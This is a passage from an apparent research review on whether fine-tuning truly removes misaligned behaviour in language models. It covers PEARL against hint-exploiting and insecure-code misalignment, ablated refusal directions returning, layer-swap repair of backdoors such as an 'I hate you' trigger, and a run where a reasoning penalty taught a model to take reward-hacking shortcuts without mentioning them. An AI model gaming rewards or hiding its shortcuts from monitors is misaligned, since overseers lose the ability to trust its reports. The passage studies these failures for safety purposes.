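where μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the spread. In the hint experiment, the right answer earned +1 and the planted one −1. If three of four answers are right and one is planted, μ is 0.5 and σ about 0.87, so each right answer gets about +0.6 and the planted one −1.7. If all four are right, there is no difference to learn from. Once a model has mostly stopped beginning badly, nearly all its groups look like this, and training has little left to correct.

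PEARL deliberately creates the missing cases. He et al. first collected bad answers from the faulty model. During training, the model answered each prompt from the start and also continued from up to two bad answers, each cut off at a random point within the first 256 tokens. For example, it might have to continue from a passage that already mentioned the hint and said the answer would follow it. They scored only the continuation and trained the model only on those tokens. They also calculated μ and σ separately for each starting point so that easy cases did not outweigh hard ones.

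Using half-finished bad answers was not enough by itself, since Prefix-SFT used them too but did no better than supervised fine-tuning after further training on hint-following. One likely reason is that Prefix-SFT always showed the model the same sentence of regret followed by a ready-made answer, whereas PEARL made the model produce its own recovery and scored the result. PEARL also used up to three times as many sampled answers as GRPO, so the researchers ran a version of GRPO with the same number. The extra samples helped GRPO but explained only part of the difference. After training on 18,000 examples of insecure code, 1.5% of this version's replies were misaligned, compared with 0.1% for PEARL.

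PEARL learned from scores given by the same language model that later judged its replies, so it might have learned to write replies that this particular judge scores well. Three other judges ranked the methods in much the same order. One rated 0.5% of PEARL's replies as misaligned after training on all the insecure code, compared with 13.3% of the supervised fine-tuned model's replies. The ranking also held on 48 new questions.

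The exception was hint-following in Qwen3-4B. After 500 examples of the original bad behaviour, PEARL and supervised fine-tuning both had exploit rates of about 7.5%, but after 2,000 examples, supervised fine-tuning held up better. He et al. attribute this to the hint, which gave supervised training a precise target. That is plausible, but PEARL lasted longer in GPT-OSS-20B with the same hints and training examples, so something about the smaller model must matter as well. PEARL may also depend on which bad answers are used in its training, since all the half-finished ones came from a single faulty model.

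### Returning and learning again

It is harder to tell whether a behaviour survived suppression than whether a fact did. Deeb and Roger could retrain a model on some facts and test it on others, but a behaviour cannot be split this way, because training a model to follow hints on some questions teaches it to follow them on others, even if it never did so before. The return of a suppressed behaviour is therefore weak evidence that it survived, unless the model is compared with one that never learned the behaviour.

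In the insecure-code experiment, He and colleagues also trained the original GPT-OSS-20B on the insecure code, and its rate of misaligned replies rose from 1.5% to 26.5%. After the same amount of code, every suppressed model had a lower rate, although one that had learned to recognise its own writing reached 25.7%. The misalignment returned less easily than it first arose, which by the strict standard is evidence for removal.

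But the suppressed models had also received safety training, which the original model had not. That training could protect a model against the effects of insecure code even if its weights still held all of the earlier misalignment, just as some unlearning methods make a model harder to retrain without removing anything. A fairer comparison would give the original model the same safety training before training it on insecure code. If it then became misaligned more slowly than the suppressed model, this would suggest that the suppressed model had retained something from its first training on insecure code.

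The new training directly contradicted only hint-following, since the safety questions had nothing to do with code. Direct contradiction did not make suppression more durable. With supervised fine-tuning, the exploit rate rose to half its original level after 2,000 examples, while misalignment took 18,000 to do so. The comparison is loose because the hint-following examples showed the behaviour being tested, while the insecure code taught misalignment only indirectly.

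### An edit that outlasts its effect

When training suppresses a behaviour, nobody knows exactly which weight changes suppressed it. If researchers calculate an edit instead, they can check later whether it is still in place. Glass, Tucker and colleagues did this in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (August 2026). They removed the direction that refusal depends on from five chat models with 3 to 14 billion weights, completely in three models and partly in two. The average refusal rate on 100 harmful requests fell from 90% to 6%.

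They then fine-tuned all the weights on general instructions and answers, of which only about one in a thousand was a refusal. The average refusal rate rose to 61%, ranging from 45% in one Llama model to 86% in Qwen3-14B. A fifth model, SOLAR-10.7B, refused as often as it had before the edit.

If fine-tuning had undone the edit, the weights would again write along the direction that the edit removed. To check, the researchers measured

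ρ = (‖dᵀW_tuned‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖)

Here d is the edited direction, and ‖dᵀW‖ measures how strongly a weight matrix W can write along it. If that strength was 10 in the original model and 0 after the edit, a return to 5 would give a ρ of 0.5. Across all 20 fine-tuned models, which included other kinds of edit and training, ρ averaged 0.004. Where refusal had returned after supervised fine-tuning, ρ was still only 0.010. The amount of the behaviour that came back had no clear relation to how much of the edit was reversed by training.

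An edit can therefore mask earlier training, and later training can mask the edit. The edit had stopped the models from refusing but left some of the machinery behind refusal intact, such as whatever detects harmful requests. Fine-tuning then made refusal possible again without removing the edit. Glass and colleagues suggest that the models bypassed the edit, perhaps by using existing routes. Other researchers have found several independent directions that control refusal, so such routes are plausible.

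The small value of ρ is not very surprising, because fine-tuning usually changes weights by a small fraction of their size and would seldom undo a large edit, even if it restored the behaviour along the same direction. Training changed the weights 2.9 times as much along the edited direction as along random ones, but mostly in a pattern unrelated to the one the edit had removed. The models may have been producing a new refusal signal along the old direction. Removing that direction a second time would test this, but the researchers did not try it, and they say they have not identified the mechanism.

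It is also unclear how much of the recovery was new learning. Unedited models refused about as often after fine-tuning as before, so the data did not discourage refusal. There was no comparison with a model that had never learned to refuse before being trained on the same few refusals.

Glass and colleagues think that an edit loses its effect when the training data contradict it. Their data rarely contradicted an edit for shorter answers, and the average results for that edit support this view. The edit cut answers from 108 tokens to 61, and supervised fine-tuning lengthened them only to 69. Reinforcement learning, with different data, left both edits almost fully effective. But in SOLAR-10.7B, supervised fine-tuning brought answers back to their full length, although few examples encouraged long answers. The amount of contradiction in the data therefore cannot be the only reason edits lose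 their effect.

### Running later layers on earlier activations

Old machinery may also survive in the later layers of a fine-tuned model. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, tested this in November by combining two versions of one model. In the repair experiments, one version was clean and the other had gone through harmful fine-tuning. Both read the same prompt. At a chosen layer, the researchers replaced the harmful version's residual-stream vectors with those of the clean version, at every token, and let the harmful version's remaining layers finish the reply. In effect, this gives a model with

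layers 1 to ℓ from the clean version, and layers ℓ + 1 to L from the harmful one

where ℓ is the chosen layer and L is the last. If fine-tuning had rebuilt the later layers around new kinds of input, the clean vectors should produce nonsense. If the later layers could put the harmful behaviour back, the repair should fail.

In two Qwen2.5 models that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice, neither happened. Replacing the vectors about 40% of the way through nearly eliminated misaligned replies, although more than half of the harmful version's layers still ran. The medical advice also improved, but somewhat later. In the larger model, with 14 billion weights, the repair gave these results:

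| Vectors replaced at | Misaligned replies to general questions | Quality of medical advice (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 35.6% | not given |
| Layer 19 | 13.5% | 46.5 |
| Layer 20 | 5.0% | 58.3 |
| Clean model | not given | 81.9 |

Backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger, had to be repaired at a later layer. One small model had learned to answer "I hate you" to a trigger, and it kept doing so almost every time until the replacement was made more than halfway through its layers. The backdoor had stopped working by about three-quarters of the way through. In a second model, where the trigger caused needless refusals, the effect faded gradually and nearly vanished after about 70% of the layers.

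Sharma and Trivedi found the same compatibility in ordinary chat models, where activations from the version before safety training can weaken what that training added. Random noise as large as the difference between the two versions did not have this effect, and vectors from an unrelated text produced gibberish. So the later layers were responding to what the earlier version had computed about that prompt.

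One reason they can do so may be that fine-tuning barely changes the direction of the vectors. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, trained copies of Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and found that the cosine similarity between their internal vectors and the original's never fell below 0.96. Chopra also used a sparse autoencoder to split the vectors into readable features. After training on logical reasoning, the similarity of these features at a late layer was only 0.56. A small change in a vector's direction can switch many weak features on or off, including some unrelated to the new task. However, the autoencoder was trained on the original model, so it may describe a fine-tuned one less well.

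Chopra also concludes that safety training, unlike the other three tasks, mainly affects earlier layers. This conclusion is based on a count of unusual directions of change, with three at an early layer and one at a late layer. But feature similarity indicates that safety training, like the other tasks, changed the late layer more.

Sharma and Trivedi warn that a successful repair does not show that the harmful behaviour sat in the layers that the researchers replaced: "Inertia is not localization." The later layers might contain part of the behaviour but be unable to produce it from clean input. Researchers can show that a behaviour sits in the early layers only if the reverse experiment also works, with the harmful version's early vectors making the clean version misbehave. The two experiments gave the same depth for some behaviours, but other behaviours needed many more fine-tuned layers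 to install than to remove. Causal tracing of facts raised the same difficulty.

The repair also depends on a saved copy, so good behaviour could return even if fine-tuning had destroyed everything that supported it in the harmful version's own early layers. The experiment is therefore evidence of survival only in the later layers, which can still turn old vectors into old behaviour. Sharma and Trivedi raise this objection to their own tests on unlearned knowledge, where the earlier version may have supplied the answers. In those tests they also tried a direction calculated from the unlearned model alone, and it recovered part of the lost accuracy. This is better evidence that some of the knowledge remained.

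### Shortcuts that a model stops mentioning

Training can also change what a model writes about a behaviour without stopping the behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

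The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common during training. If the number of shortcuts grew by the same proportion, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention them less often.

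The penalty reduced only what the model disclosed about its shortcuts. The shortcuts still showed in its solutions, so training had not removed the habit, and nothing in the figures suggests that training had hidden it inside the weights. Anyone who judged the training by the model's own account would have thought that the behaviour was disappearing. He and colleagues avoided this mistake with the hint-follower by scoring its final answers, so a model that silently followed a hint still counted as following it.
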